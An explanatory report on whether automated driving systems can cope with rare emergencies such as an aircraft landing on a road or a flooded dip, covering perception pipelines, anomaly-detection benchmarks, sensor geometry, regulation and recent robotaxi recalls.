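# Whether self-driving systems can handle unexpected emergencies, such as a crashing aircraft or a flooded road, without situational reasoning

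## What the question asks and how a self-driving system works

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human driver's continuous control. Such systems already carry paying passengers in several American cities. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, claims to provide more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Engineers train much of the software on recorded driving, which is mostly uneventful, so some emergencies resemble almost nothing in the recordings. A person in such an emergency can usually work out what is happening from things learned elsewhere in life. The question is whether a self-driving system can handle the same emergency without such reasoning.

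One unexpected emergency is a light aircraft coming down on a freeway, which is rare but does happen. According to Vanguard's *Plane crashes into traffic during emergency landing in Florida* (2025), a small Beechcraft with engine trouble hit a Toyota Camry in evening traffic on Interstate 95 near Orlando in December 2025. The plane came to rest across several lanes, and one of its wheels lay loose on the road. It was the second aircraft to land on a road in Central Florida that day. In Gainesville, Georgia, a pilot whose engine failed after take-off tried to glide back, realised he was too far away and landed on a main road, where the plane struck three cars and knocked a fuel tank into one of them, according to The Independent's *Small plane makes emergency landing on a busy Georgia road*.

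The other emergency is a flooded road. Heavy rain has filled a dip, and the lane markings disappear under flat brown water and reappear on the far side. A driver can't tell from the surface whether the water is ankle-deep or deep enough to float the car. This difficulty is almost the reverse of the aircraft's, because everyone has seen water on a road, but the danger comes from its depth, which no one can see.

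### Detecting, interpreting and responding

In an emergency, a self-driving car must detect that something is there, interpret what it means, and respond well, and it can fail at each of these tasks separately. People often run them together when they ask whether a car that handled an emergency badly saw the hazard. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, lists detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, and preparing and executing a response, as distinct parts of the driving task.

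A crash in March 2023 shows how a self-driving system can detect an object but misinterpret it. A driverless car from Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, had located the bus correctly, so better sensors would not have helped. *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by the automation researcher Missy Cummings in IEEE Spectrum, explains that a software model had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and the system used that estimate instead of the lidar data.

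Other failures occur later, after the car has detected the hazard and started to respond. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, publishes the defect reports that companies must file when they recall a vehicle. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing, then set off again before the lights had gone out. A flood in San Antonio led to another Waymo recall, which the Los Angeles Times covered in *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going.

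Often an outsider cannot tell which task failed. In the spring of 2026, Waymo cars drove at speed into closed freeway construction zones. This happened six times in Phoenix, where the cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them, and then seven times in one day in the San Francisco Bay Area, where they drove between the cones marking off a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the Bay Area cars had failed to recognise the zone "and/or" wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. The first is a failure of interpretation and the second a failure of response, but they look identical from the roadside. Waymo's remedy addressed both, and the company also instructed the cars to slow down whenever they detected that they might be in such a zone.

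Sataua reported that three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 on 5 November 2026. Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department also cited a Waymo that had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars running a traffic break, a manoeuvre in which police hold back all the traffic behind them. To a system that tracks vehicles and speeds, a traffic break can look like some slow cars with open road beyond. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. The company said no one was hurt in these incidents.

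A system may also respond well to something it has not interpreted, simply because it brakes for anything solid in its path. One of the main points in dispute is how many emergencies a vehicle can handle this way.

### One cycle of driving

Most self-driving systems grew out of a modular design, a chain of components that engineers develop separately. The whole chain runs many times a second.

A self-driving system starts with data from its sensors. Cameras, typically six to eight around the vehicle, capture colour, texture, signs and brake lights. Lidar produces a three-dimensional cloud of points that gives the shape and distance of whatever reflected the laser. Radar is coarser, but it measures speed directly and works better in rain and darkness. Many systems also carry a detailed map of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights, and work out their position by matching sensor data against it. On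 a flooded road, the map still correctly shows a lane where the water is.

Perception turns this input into a description of the surroundings, usually a list of objects, each with a category (car, cyclist, pedestrian), a size, a position and a velocity. Some systems add an occupancy grid, which divides the space around the car into small cells and marks which ones contain something.

The prediction step estimates where each moving object will be over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. For a car in a turning lane, it might assign a high probability to turning and a low one to going straight.

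The planner then chooses the vehicle's own path and speed. A common method is to generate many candidate paths, each a series of points that the vehicle would reach at set times, and to give every candidate a score such as

cost = a × collision risk + b × broken rules + c × discomfort + d × delay

where engineers set the weights a to d or a model learns them. The planner picks the cheapest path. If the weight on broken rules is high, a car will wait behind an obstacle for a long time before it crosses a solid line. That is sensible on almost every day of the year. Finally a controller converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and braking, and the cycle starts again with fresh sensor data.

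Each stage of a modular system relies on the output of the stage before it, so an early error can spread. If the perception stage labels a landed aircraft as a truck, the prediction stage will forecast that it keeps to a lane, and the planner will leave only enough room for a truck, which is much narrower than the aircraft's wingspan. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, name this spread of errors as a main drawback of the modular design, along with its dependence on hand-written rules in situations that the rule-writers did not foresee.

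An end-to-end model replaces the chain plan(predict(perceive(sensor data))) with one trained network that takes in sensor data and outputs a driving path. Engineers train it largely by imitation learning, adjusting the network until its paths match those of recorded drivers, and sometimes also by trial and error in simulation. The main advantage is that engineers don't have to decide in advance what information each component should pass to the next. If good drivers slow down when the cars ahead throw up unusual spray, the network can learn to do the same without a category called "spray". Some networks combine the two designs by keeping perception and planning as recognisable parts but training them together.

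Hu and colleagues credit these models with showing that a network can learn complex driving directly from data, but they also find them opaque and fragile in the long tail, the many kinds of event that are rare individually but not collectively. The opacity matters for the distinction drawn above because when a modular system drives into water, an engineer can look up the perception module's output and how the planner used it, but a plain end-to-end network has no such record. Vision-language-action models, a newer family that can produce written reasoning alongside a driving path, are partly an attempt to restore that record.

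### Where a system may drive, and who is driving

Every robotaxi system is limited to an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which it is approved to drive. When it cannot continue, it is designed to bring the car to what regulators call a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that makes a crash less likely.

SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the usual scale of automation, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). The important division is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car may steer, brake and change lanes, but it only assists the driver. Under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), issued by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), the driver remains responsible throughout, and the rules acknowledge that the system may fail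 to recognise some conditions. So when a Level 2 car approaches a flooded road, the driver is supposed to decide what to do. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving within the conditions it is designed for, though at Level 3 a person must still take over on request. Robotaxis are Level 4. They are also limited to the conditions they are designed for, but no one inside has to be ready to take over, so the question matters most for them.

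Limiting the domain helps much more with flooded roads than with crashing aircraft. Forecasters can predict heavy rain, so a company can keep its cars away from low-lying roads until it has passed. Engine failures can't be forecast, so a company could exclude falling aircraft from the domain only by keeping its cars off freeways and main roads altogether. UNECE describes an automated driving system as able to manage every situation "reasonably expected" within its domain, and it is debatable whether a falling aircraft qualifies. The European Commission's regulation leaves less room for debate because its critical scenarios expressly include unexpected conditions of exceptionally low probability.

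In June 2026 a UN vehicle forum approved global rules that require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The January draft used the fuller phrase "competent and careful human driver", as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Part of the package, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet law. The United Nations (2026) circulated a draft that counts as adopted only after a six-month period for objections ends. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the human driver as a "technology-neutral comparator" and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it. On that reading, a system could pass without situational reasoning if it drove as well as a competent human.

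### What a competent driver works out

Situational reasoning here means using observation and general knowledge to work out what is happening, what will happen next and which usual rules no longer apply. The human-factors engineer Mica Endsley gave the standard account of the first two parts in 1995, in work that drew heavily on pilots. She divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a scene, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what they will do next. Each level requires more general knowledge than the one before.

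In the aircraft case, a driver perceives a winged shape that is low, ahead, growing and lined up with the road. Comprehending it takes some knowledge of aeroplanes, which do not fly that low over traffic unless they are landing. A pilot who is landing here has probably lost power and cannot climb away for another try. The driver can also guess what the pilot is trying to do. CBS News' *Small plane crashes into vehicles during emergency landing in Gainesville* reports that the pilot in Georgia told investigators he had tried for the safest location possible, and a driver who guesses as much can leave the gap open. The driver can then project that the plane will touch down along the line of the road and slide a long way, with wings about three lanes wide, that there will be debris and perhaps fuel, and that people will then climb out on foot.

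This is different from projecting current motion forward. The European Commission defines time to collision as the time left before impact if no one's speed changes. For two vehicles in line, that is the distance between them divided by their closing speed. The figure is useful in ordinary traffic, but a driver who understands that the aircraft is about to land also knows that its speed will change a great deal.

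The sooner a driver understands an emergency, the more distance they have to respond. A car at 65 miles per hour covers about 29 metres per second. It needs about 84 metres and nearly six seconds to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the rate UNECE uses to define an imminent collision. A driver who understands the emergency two seconds sooner gains 58 metres, more than two-thirds of that stopping distance. That driver will also see that some habits no longer apply. Stopping on a freeway is normally a bad idea but may now be right, although the traffic behind might not have noticed the emergency yet.

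On the flooded road, perception picks up a flat surface, missing lane markings and perhaps a stalled car with water up to its doors. Comprehension draws on everyday physics. Water collects in dips, so the middle will be deeper than the edge, and the waterline on the stalled car gives a rough idea of the depth. Projection adds that the water may still be rising, that moving water can push a car sideways and that the road surface underneath may have washed away. Under the usual rules, a green light and an open lane suggest that the way ahead is passable, but they are no guide here. Turning around, which would be odd on most roads, is the obvious thing to do.

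Endsley was describing people. Applied to a machine, her levels specify what information must be available by the time the vehicle acts, but not how the vehicle produces it. The definition of situational reasoning doesn't specify this either. A network might arrive at the equivalent of "that plane is landing" without any step an engineer could identify, and whether that counts as reasoning depends partly on how the word is defined.

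### Three answers

Steve Shwartz, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in The Gradient in 2021 that driving requires reasoning (*Are Self-Driving Cars Really Safer Than Human Drivers?*). People handle situations such as a flooded road with common sense, he wrote, since driving school doesn't cover them, and there may be billions of such odd cases, far too many for developers to list or collect examples of. Cummings argued more bluntly in IEEE Spectrum in 2023 that the AI in cars cannot understand a situation or its context at all. Both wrote before the current generation of models, and Shwartz's premise that no one knew how to build common sense into a computer is much less convincing now. His point that the amount of common sense a vehicle needs depends on its domain has held up better, since a campus shuttle at walking pace needs very little.

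Others think generic avoidance and caution are enough. On this view, a car only has to detect that something large is in the way, steer for free space or brake, and stop and request human help if the situation remains unclear. It does not have to identify the object as an aircraft. The general safety record gives this view some support. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 serious crashes involving driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 and found that, where the Waymo was at fault, the mistake was nearly always too much caution. Waymo claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. But the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer pointed out to Sataua that the software keeps changing, so past miles may not reflect how the present system performs, and such totals mostly cover ordinary traffic.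 Caution can also contribute to crashes. One of the 78 began when a Waymo stopped in the right-hand lane of a freeway with no shoulder. An SUV swung out to pass it and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

The remaining answer is that enough data will produce the ability without a separate reasoning step. A network trained on a vast amount of driving may have learned how people behave around large, strange or badly placed objects in general, including aircraft. Someone who believes this can accept nearly everything Shwartz wrote about common sense and deny only that it needs its own component. The advocate of caution makes the more radical claim that a car doesn't need common sense in most emergencies.

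## Detecting an object that fits no learned category

Before a car can avoid an aircraft, its perception software has to detect that something is there. Most perception networks are closed-set classifiers: engineers fix a list of categories before training, and the network must assign every input to one of them. The widely used list from Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street scenes, has 19 categories. They include cars, trucks, people, road, vegetation and sky, but not aircraft.

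### Why a closed-set classifier has no "none of these"

For each object, pixel or lidar point, the network computes one raw score per category, z(1) to z(K) for K categories. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities:

p(k) = exp z(k) / [exp z(1) + exp z(2) + … + exp z(K)]

The denominator is the sum of the numerators for all the known categories, so the probabilities always add up to one. All of the probability goes to those categories, however little the input resembles any of them.

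A classifier can assign a high probability to a label with almost no evidence for it. For example, if a network is trained to recognize only cars, trucks, pedestrians and cyclists, and an aircraft produces the raw scores 0.5, 2, −1 and −1, softmax gives "truck" 76%, "car" 17% and the other two just under 4% each. The 76% means only that the input looks more like a truck than like the three alternatives. Subtracting 5 from every raw score would make the evidence for each category far weaker but leave the probabilities unchanged, because the factor exp(−5) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

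Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, note that trained networks tend to be overconfident even about objects unlike any in their training data. In a lidar test by Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, a network labelled a chair on the road "other vehicle" with high certainty. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show an armchair that a closed-set network labelled as road. Labelling the armchair as road is the more worrying mistake, because a car will still try to avoid a chair it has labelled as a vehicle.

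Object detectors, which draw boxes around things, can also drop an object. Many score each category separately and discard any box whose best score falls below a threshold. Others have a "background" category, which is the closest they come to "none of these" but in practice means there is nothing to track. Either way, an aircraft that scores poorly in every object category is left out of the list of objects.

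### Adding a category for everything else

Engineers can train the network on an extra category, "unknown object", using things that the sensors recorded in existing driving datasets but that fit none of the training categories. Li and colleagues found that a few repetitive things dominate these examples, such as rubbish bins, parking meters and lamps, so a network can learn to spot street furniture without learning anything general about unfamiliar objects. Adding the category also reduced a combined score for finding and outlining known objects from 52.7 to 27.0 out of 100.

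They had much more success with invented objects. Their program picks a random patch of road in a lidar scan and lays a smooth random pattern over it (Perlin noise, a computer graphics technique). It lifts the points where the pattern is strongest, keeps the largest lump and labels it an anomaly. The researchers scored the detector by average precision, which measures how well it ranks anomalous points ahead of normal ones (100% is perfect). Training on the leftovers alone gave 2%, and training on the lumps alone gave 67%. Adding the leftovers to the lumps as slightly less certain examples raised the figure to 74%, and the score for known objects stayed at 52.4.

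A generic "unknown" category can work, but it depends heavily on what the engineers put into it. These lumps all rise out of the road surface, so they probably represent debris well but falling objects poorly.

### Marking space as filled without naming what fills it

Lidar makes it possible to avoid categories altogether. If a pulse comes back from 40 metres away, something there reflected it. To fill in an occupancy grid, the software marks the cells along the pulse's path as empty and the cell where it bounced back as filled, and leaves the cells behind that one as unknown. Because single measurements are noisy, a grid often keeps a running total for each cell, the log-odds

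log[p / (1 − p)]

where p is the probability that the cell is filled. Every pulse that stops in the cell adds to the total, and every pulse that passes through subtracts from it. Nothing in this procedure needs the word "aircraft". A wing lying across two lanes fills cells in the same way as the side of a lorry.

Grids also produce false alarms, because steam, spray and a drifting plastic bag can all reflect laser pulses, and a grid alone can't show which of them a car could safely drive through. The road reflects pulses too, so the software must identify which returns come from the ground before it can pick out objects. Nekrasov and colleagues point out that methods for removing the ground are sensitive to their settings and miss many smaller objects. A wide margin for what counts as ground removes a plank along with the asphalt, while a narrow one leaves a bump in the road marked as an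 obstacle. Neither error matters much for detecting a landed aircraft, which stands well above the road, but either could matter for detecting pieces that break off it.

### Scoring how unfamiliar something looks

Anomaly detection usually keeps the closed-set network and adds a number that indicates how unfamiliar each pixel or point is. The oldest and simplest version uses the largest softmax probability:

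anomaly score = 1 − max p(k)

In the example above, the aircraft scores 0.24, while a pickup truck that the network rates as half car and half truck scores 0.5. The pickup therefore appears more unusual than the aircraft, because the score measures uncertainty between known categories, which is often different from unfamiliarity.

The energy score goes back to the raw scores before softmax:

energy = −log[exp z(1) + exp z(2) + … + exp z(K)]

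A higher energy means a less familiar input. The aircraft's energy is −2.3. Subtracting 5 from every raw score does not change the softmax probabilities, but it raises the energy by 5, to 2.7. The energy score reflects the overall strength of the evidence, which softmax cancels out.

Li and colleagues use a related score. They give the network a second output for each category, trained to be higher on invented anomalies, and compare the total over all the outputs with the total over the known categories. They multiply the result by a learned weight because a fixed formula tends to suit the few categories, such as road and building, that supply most of the points in a lidar scan, and to misjudge the rare ones. Without the weight, average precision fell from 74% to 59%.

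All of these scores need a threshold, and setting it means deciding how many false alarms to accept. The standard measure is the false-positive rate at 95% recall, which Chan and colleagues use because it is relevant to safety. Researchers lower the threshold until the detector catches 95% of the anomalous pixels, then measure the share of normal pixels it also flags.

### How well detectors do on unknown road objects

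It has been hard to find test objects that detectors have not already seen in training. CODA, a 2022 collection of about 1,500 images from existing driving datasets, includes unusual items such as traffic cones and barriers, but Nekrasov and colleagues object that some of these may also occur in the training data. A detector that finds a cone in CODA has therefore not necessarily detected an unfamiliar object.

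SegmentMeIfYouCan, the camera benchmark by Chan and colleagues, has two tracks. The anomaly track has 100 photographs from the web showing 26 types of object that fit no Cityscapes category, such as animals and unusual vehicles. These objects can appear anywhere in the picture. The obstacle track has 327 photographs from Switzerland and Germany showing 31 types of object on the road, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Its scoring covers only the road area, so an aircraft on the road would count but one still in the air would not.

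Camera methods have improved greatly in both the anomaly track and the obstacle track. In *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, He, Tang and colleagues (2026) report that to catch 95% of anomalous pixels in the anomaly track, the maximum-softmax score has to flag 72% of normal ones, too many to be useful. Their method flags 3.5%. In the obstacle track the figure falls from 16.6% to 0.6%, though an older method in their comparison, Mask2Anomaly, flags only 0.2%. They use CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to compare each region with learned descriptions of the known categories. A region that matches none of them well gets a high anomaly score. This helps mostly with background such as trees and sky, where a change of colour or an odd cloud used to set off false alarms.

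Even 3.5% is a large area, about 26,000 pixels in a 1280 by 720 image. A hundred photographs also can't represent every strange thing that might appear on a road. Chan and colleagues wrote that certifying a system for deployment would require at least a larger dataset.

Anomaly detection with lidar started at a much lower level of performance. For the STU benchmark, Nekrasov and colleagues drove a vehicle with eight cameras and a 128-beam lidar past buckets, chairs, surfboards and similar objects. They recorded 70 sequences, 68 of them staged on quiet roads at up to 50 km/h, with spotters at each end watching for traffic. A typical object was under a metre tall, and only a few dozen of the roughly 100,000 points in a scan fell on anomalies. The researchers chose such objects because debris is a known cause of crashes, contributing to more than 50,000 a year between 2011 and 2014, according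 to figures they cite from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety.

Results on the benchmark have improved quickly. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) presents a method that models how the network represents each known category and scores points that fit none of them. In *ReinSeg*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) added images from eight cameras to that method and limited how much the images could alter each lidar feature. This limit was essential, since average precision dropped to 18% without it. The table compares these methods on STU's validation scans.

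| Method | Sensors | Average precision | Normal points flagged at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest raw score (baseline) | Lidar | 2.0% | 68.8% |
| Three networks combined (baseline) | Lidar | 6.9% | 37.3% |
| *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* | Lidar | 27.5% | 34.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Lidar and cameras | 35.7% | 10.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Lidar | 74.2% | 1.4% |

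The November comparison by Zhang and colleagues omits a method that Li and colleagues had published in April, with much better results from lidar alone. On STU's hidden test set, which is harder and fairer because its labels are secret, the method reached 61.3% average precision and wrongly flagged 3.3% of normal points.

Even a small false-alarm rate means many wrongly flagged points in each scan. The validation set contains 194 million points in 1,960 scans, of which 87,499 are anomalous, or about 45 per scan. To catch 95% of those, the camera-and-lidar method also flags 20.55 million normal points, or about 10,500 per scan. At the 1.4% rate of Li and colleagues, the figure would still be around 1,400. Nearly all of the 20.55 million lie on the road surface, where a false obstacle does the most harm. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* reports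 that its method's remaining uncertainty on normal points is concentrated near boundaries such as the kerb, in rare categories and at long range.

A car responds to objects more than to points, so a better guide is how many whole objects a detector finds. On the hidden test set, the best method of Li and colleagues found 26% of objects, counting an object as found if the detected region and the true one overlapped by at least half. The crude largest-raw-score baseline also found 26%, but the published scores imply that only about one in 90 of its detections was real, compared with about two in five for the new method. The 26% figure is a somewhat harsh measure of safety, since a car can brake for a chair without an accurate outline of it. But it suggests that detectors still miss, or only partly cover, many small objects on the road.

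Even if only two in every five detections were false, the error rate would be intolerable in traffic. A lidar that scans ten times a second produces 36,000 scans an hour. If only one scan in 10,000 produced a false detection, there would still be three or four an hour. Engineers can require an object to appear in several scans before the car responds, which removes many false detections but delays the car's reaction.

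### An aircraft 250 metres ahead

The typical hazard in STU is a stationary object on the road, less than a metre tall, whereas an aircraft coming in to land is large, fast and above the road. Suppose an aircraft with wings 11 metres across is flying towards a car from 250 metres away, at a height of 30 metres. It appears about 7 degrees above the horizon (arctan(30/250)) and spans about 2.5 degrees, roughly five times the width of the full Moon, so a forward camera should get a clear image of it in clear daylight. If the car is travelling at 30 metres per second and the aircraft at 33, the gap closes at 63 metres per second and they meet in about 4 seconds.

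If the car braked at 5 metres per second squared from the first instant, it would meet the aircraft only about one second later. Some pilots will land in the same direction as the traffic, which reduces the closing speed to only 3 metres per second and gives the car far more time. The aircraft then approaches from behind, so the rear sensors have to detect it.

Whether the aircraft and the oncoming car collide depends on how steeply the aircraft is descending. To hit the car, it must lose all 30 metres of height in those 4 seconds. Its height and distance then shrink in proportion, so its angle stays at 7 degrees. On a gentler glide of one metre down for every nine forward, the aircraft would still be about 15 metres up as it passed over the car, and its angle would rise to 10 degrees after two seconds and 17 after three. A steady angle and a shrinking distance therefore mean that the two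 are on course to collide. Software that tracks height can calculate this without knowing what the object is, as long as the pilot does not change course.

The aircraft's steady angle can keep it out of a lidar's view. A lidar covers a fixed vertical range, and designers usually aim most of its beams at or below the horizon, where the traffic is. A lidar with a top beam pointing 10 degrees up would have the aircraft in view throughout, if its range were long enough. With a top beam pointing 5 degrees up, it would miss the aircraft until the underside, about 1.2 metres below the middle of the fuselage, came into view at around 37 metres, leaving 0.6 seconds.

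Software can cause a similar delay even when the sensor has a clear view. A car must drive under bridges, sign gantries and branches without braking, so engineers have good reason to discard returns from well above vehicle height. A filter set at 5 metres would discard returns from this aircraft until it was about 42 metres, or two-thirds of a second, away. Commercial robotaxis may use a higher limit, or a rule that keeps returns from anything moving.

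Many systems also convert the scene into a view from above. The network of Zhang and colleagues averages lidar features over height within each cell of a ground grid before it looks for matching camera context, so an aircraft over the carriageway shares its cells with the asphalt below. Each point keeps its own lidar features, which limits the loss of information. The grid extends only 50 metres from the car in each direction, and its cells are a quarter of a metre wide. At ten scans a second, the aircraft would move 25 cells closer between scans. In an occupancy grid of that kind, no cell would stay filled long enough to accumulate much evidence that it was occupied, unless the software also estimated the motion of each cell's contents.

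Tracking software may assume that objects are on the ground. One traditional way to estimate distance from a single camera uses the point where an object touches the road:

distance = camera height / tan(angle below the horizon)

A system can calculate a car's distance from the camera's height and the angle of the car's tyres below the horizon. For a camera 1.5 metres up, an angle of 2 degrees means the car is about 43 metres away. The formula gives a meaningless answer for an aircraft in flight, because the aircraft doesn't touch the road and the bottom edge of its image lies above the horizon. Networks that estimate depth directly don't use the formula, but they learned mostly from things that stand on the ground. A tracker that records only movement across the road surface will also miss the aircraft's descent, which determines whether there will be a collision.

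Requiring several consistent detections also takes time. Five scans take half a second, during which the gap closes by 31 metres. Computing the anomaly score adds much less delay. Zhang and colleagues process a scan in 46 milliseconds, during which the gap closes by less than 3 metres.

The STU benchmark scores only objects within 50 metres, so its results cover only the last 0.8 seconds of this approach at 63 metres per second. Nekrasov and colleagues labelled anomalies out to 150 metres, or 2.4 seconds before impact, but set the shorter limit to match the labels in their main training data. Cameras have a longer range, but He and colleagues found that detectors are prone to false alarms in the sky. A method that suppresses those alarms might also be slow to flag a small aircraft against cloud.

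Detection gets much easier once the aircraft is on the ground. A fuselage across several lanes reflects many laser pulses at the same height as ordinary traffic, and a grid will mark that space as filled regardless of how the object is classified. Nekrasov and colleagues found that networks commonly label large unfamiliar objects as vehicles or pedestrians, and either label is enough to make a car try to avoid them. The loose wheel from the Florida crash is harder to detect than the aircraft. It resembles the objects used in STU, which detectors often miss.

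### The Oklahoma near miss

An incident in October 2025 briefly seemed to settle the question. An OA-1K Skyraider II, a military propeller aircraft, lost engine power near Oklahoma City. Jalopnik's *National Guard Aircraft Buzzes Tesla Before Crashing In A Field* describes how it crossed a road a few feet up, just as a Tesla came round a curve. The driver, Matthew Topchian, swerved away from it and then back to avoid an oncoming van. The aircraft hit power lines and came down in a field, and both people on board were unhurt.

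Topchian posted his dashcam video on TikTok. When someone there asked whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving software had been on, he replied that he was driving manually. He thought the software was very good but that it "woulda absolutely macked that plane". Others reposted the video with the claim that the software had dodged the plane, and the claim reached millions of people. One admirer praised "situational awareness on wheels", according to Gizmodo's *Don’t Listen to Tesla Fans on Social Media*. Electrek's *Tesla driver avoids plane crash caught on video, fans falsely credit self-driving* reports that Elon Musk's mother and the Russian outlet RT also shared it. The man behind one of the most popular posts refused to take it down, even after X attached a correction.

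Neither Topchian's guess about what the software would have done nor his admirers' claim is a test of it. Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 system, so Topchian would have been responsible for avoiding the aircraft even if he had switched on the software. The video shows how little warning a driver can get. The curve hid the aircraft until it was very close, and a sensor with a longer range or a wider view would not have detected it around the bend.

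Press coverage appears to contain no confirmed case of an automated driving system encountering a descending aircraft, though one may have gone unreported. For now, the argument about how such a system would cope relies on geometry and on tests with much smaller objects.

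## Judging whether a flooded road can be crossed

Driverless cars encountered floodwater repeatedly in 2026. Some drove into it, and others stopped at water that the rest of the traffic was getting through. The cars had to judge traversability, meaning whether a vehicle can safely drive over or through a surface. For water, this depends mainly on depth and current, and cameras, lidar and radar measure neither.

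### Why water is hard to sense

Calm water reflects more light when viewed from a lower angle. From a camera 1.5 metres above the road, the line of sight to a puddle 30 metres ahead meets the surface at less than 3 degrees. By Fresnel's equations for reflection, a puddle at that angle reflects about 73% of the light, compared with 40% for one 10 metres away and 2% for one directly below. So while the car still has room to stop, the camera mostly records reflections of the sky or the buildings beyond. A low sun adds glare. The road under the water is visible only at close range, and not at all if the water is muddy. According to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026), even shallow-looking water can hide stalled vehicles, washed-out pavement or a fast current.

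Lidar has a related problem. Most of a pulse that strikes water at a shallow angle bounces forward and never returns to the car. Malone, Demmel and Glaser (2026) drove a car with cameras and a 64-beam lidar up to water hazards at five sites around Brisbane, mostly after a major flood in early 2025. They report in *FRED* that lidar often returns no reliable points across most of the water, so they labelled the water only in the camera images. Anyone who wants labelled lidar points has to copy the labels across from those images.

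Generic obstacle avoidance can fail at a flooded dip because the water sends very little light back to the lidar, so the occupancy grid shows no obstacle there. A car that brakes for anything solid will stop for an aircraft's fuselage but drive into the flood. Reflections can also make objects appear in the wrong place. If a pulse glances off the water, hits a tree and returns by the same route, the software will place the tree below the road because it assumes the pulse travelled in a straight line.

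The gap in the data is still useful, because dry asphalt 15 metres away nearly always produces a return. A hole in the point cloud where the map shows a lane suggests water, or at least a reason to slow down.

Polarisation is another clue, because water reflects horizontally polarised light more strongly than vertically polarised light (51% against 30% for the puddle 10 metres away). A camera with polarising filters can measure the difference. *3D tracking of water hazards with polarized stereo cameras* (Nguyen, Milford and Mahony, 2017) reports using a pair of such cameras, with a correction for the polarisation of the sky, to detect water more than 100 metres away. The test data covered only about 2 km of driving, and the method locates water but does not measure its depth.

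### Finding the water in a camera image

Malone and colleagues tested five existing camera models on their flood recordings. They scored each model by intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and real water overlap, divided by the total area covered by either. A model that marks exactly half the water and nothing else scores 50%.

One model has a layer that focuses on reflections. The researchers trained it on the recording from one site, Mount Cotton, where it scored 87%, but it scored between 7% and 31% at the other four sites. The remaining models, which other groups had trained for off-road driving, flood monitoring or general water detection, scored between 0% and 43%. These scores may slightly overstate how well the models detect water. A model gets 100% on an image without water if it reports none, so even a model that never reported water would score above zero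 at any site with some dry images.

All five models detected water less accurately at greater distances. In one published example, the reflection-trained model misses most of the flood at moderate range but finds it close up. This matters because a car travelling at 40 mph needs about 32 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The models also reported water that wasn't there, which would make a car brake unnecessarily in traffic. These errors often occurred where a shadow or uneven surface changed the look of the road.

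These are research models, and most were trained on few images of flooded roads taken from a driver's position. A company with a large fleet can collect far more examples, and in the San Antonio case below, a commercial system detected floodwater. But Malone and colleagues found no earlier public dataset that recorded flooded roads with a full set of vehicle sensors, so outsiders have had little data for testing such systems.

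Flooding also makes it harder for a car to recognise where it is. The researchers tried eight programs that match a camera image to stored pictures of the same road. All eight were right every time on dry roads, but on flooded roads accuracy fell by an average of 5 to 8 percentage points for seven programs and 18 for the eighth. A robotaxi also has satellite positioning and lidar, so it would not usually be lost, but it may need an accurate position to work out how deep the water is.

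### Estimating the depth

Most methods look for something of known size standing in the water. If h is its height and r is the share of it under water, then

depth = h × r

A sedan's wheel is about 63 cm tall, so if water covers 40% of it, the water is about 25 cm deep. If the share is misjudged as 50%, the estimate rises to nearly 32 cm, which is enough to change the decision to cross.

In *Knowledge-Guided Vision-Language Inference for Image-Based Urban Flood Depth Estimation*, Liu, Mohammadi and Taylor (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, estimate the water depth in 654 flood photographs taken by residents of New York City and the surrounding area. Using only its general knowledge, the model was off by 15.6 cm on average. The researchers then gave it the dimensions of eight kinds of object, including cars, people, kerbs and fire hydrants, broken down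 into 63 landmarks such as the top of a wheel arch or a person's ankle, and ran each photograph again. The average error fell to 8.75 cm. The estimate improved in 69% of the photographs and stayed the same or got worse in the rest. The model's estimates were compared with the residents' own, so part of the measured error may be theirs. A newer model might also do better.

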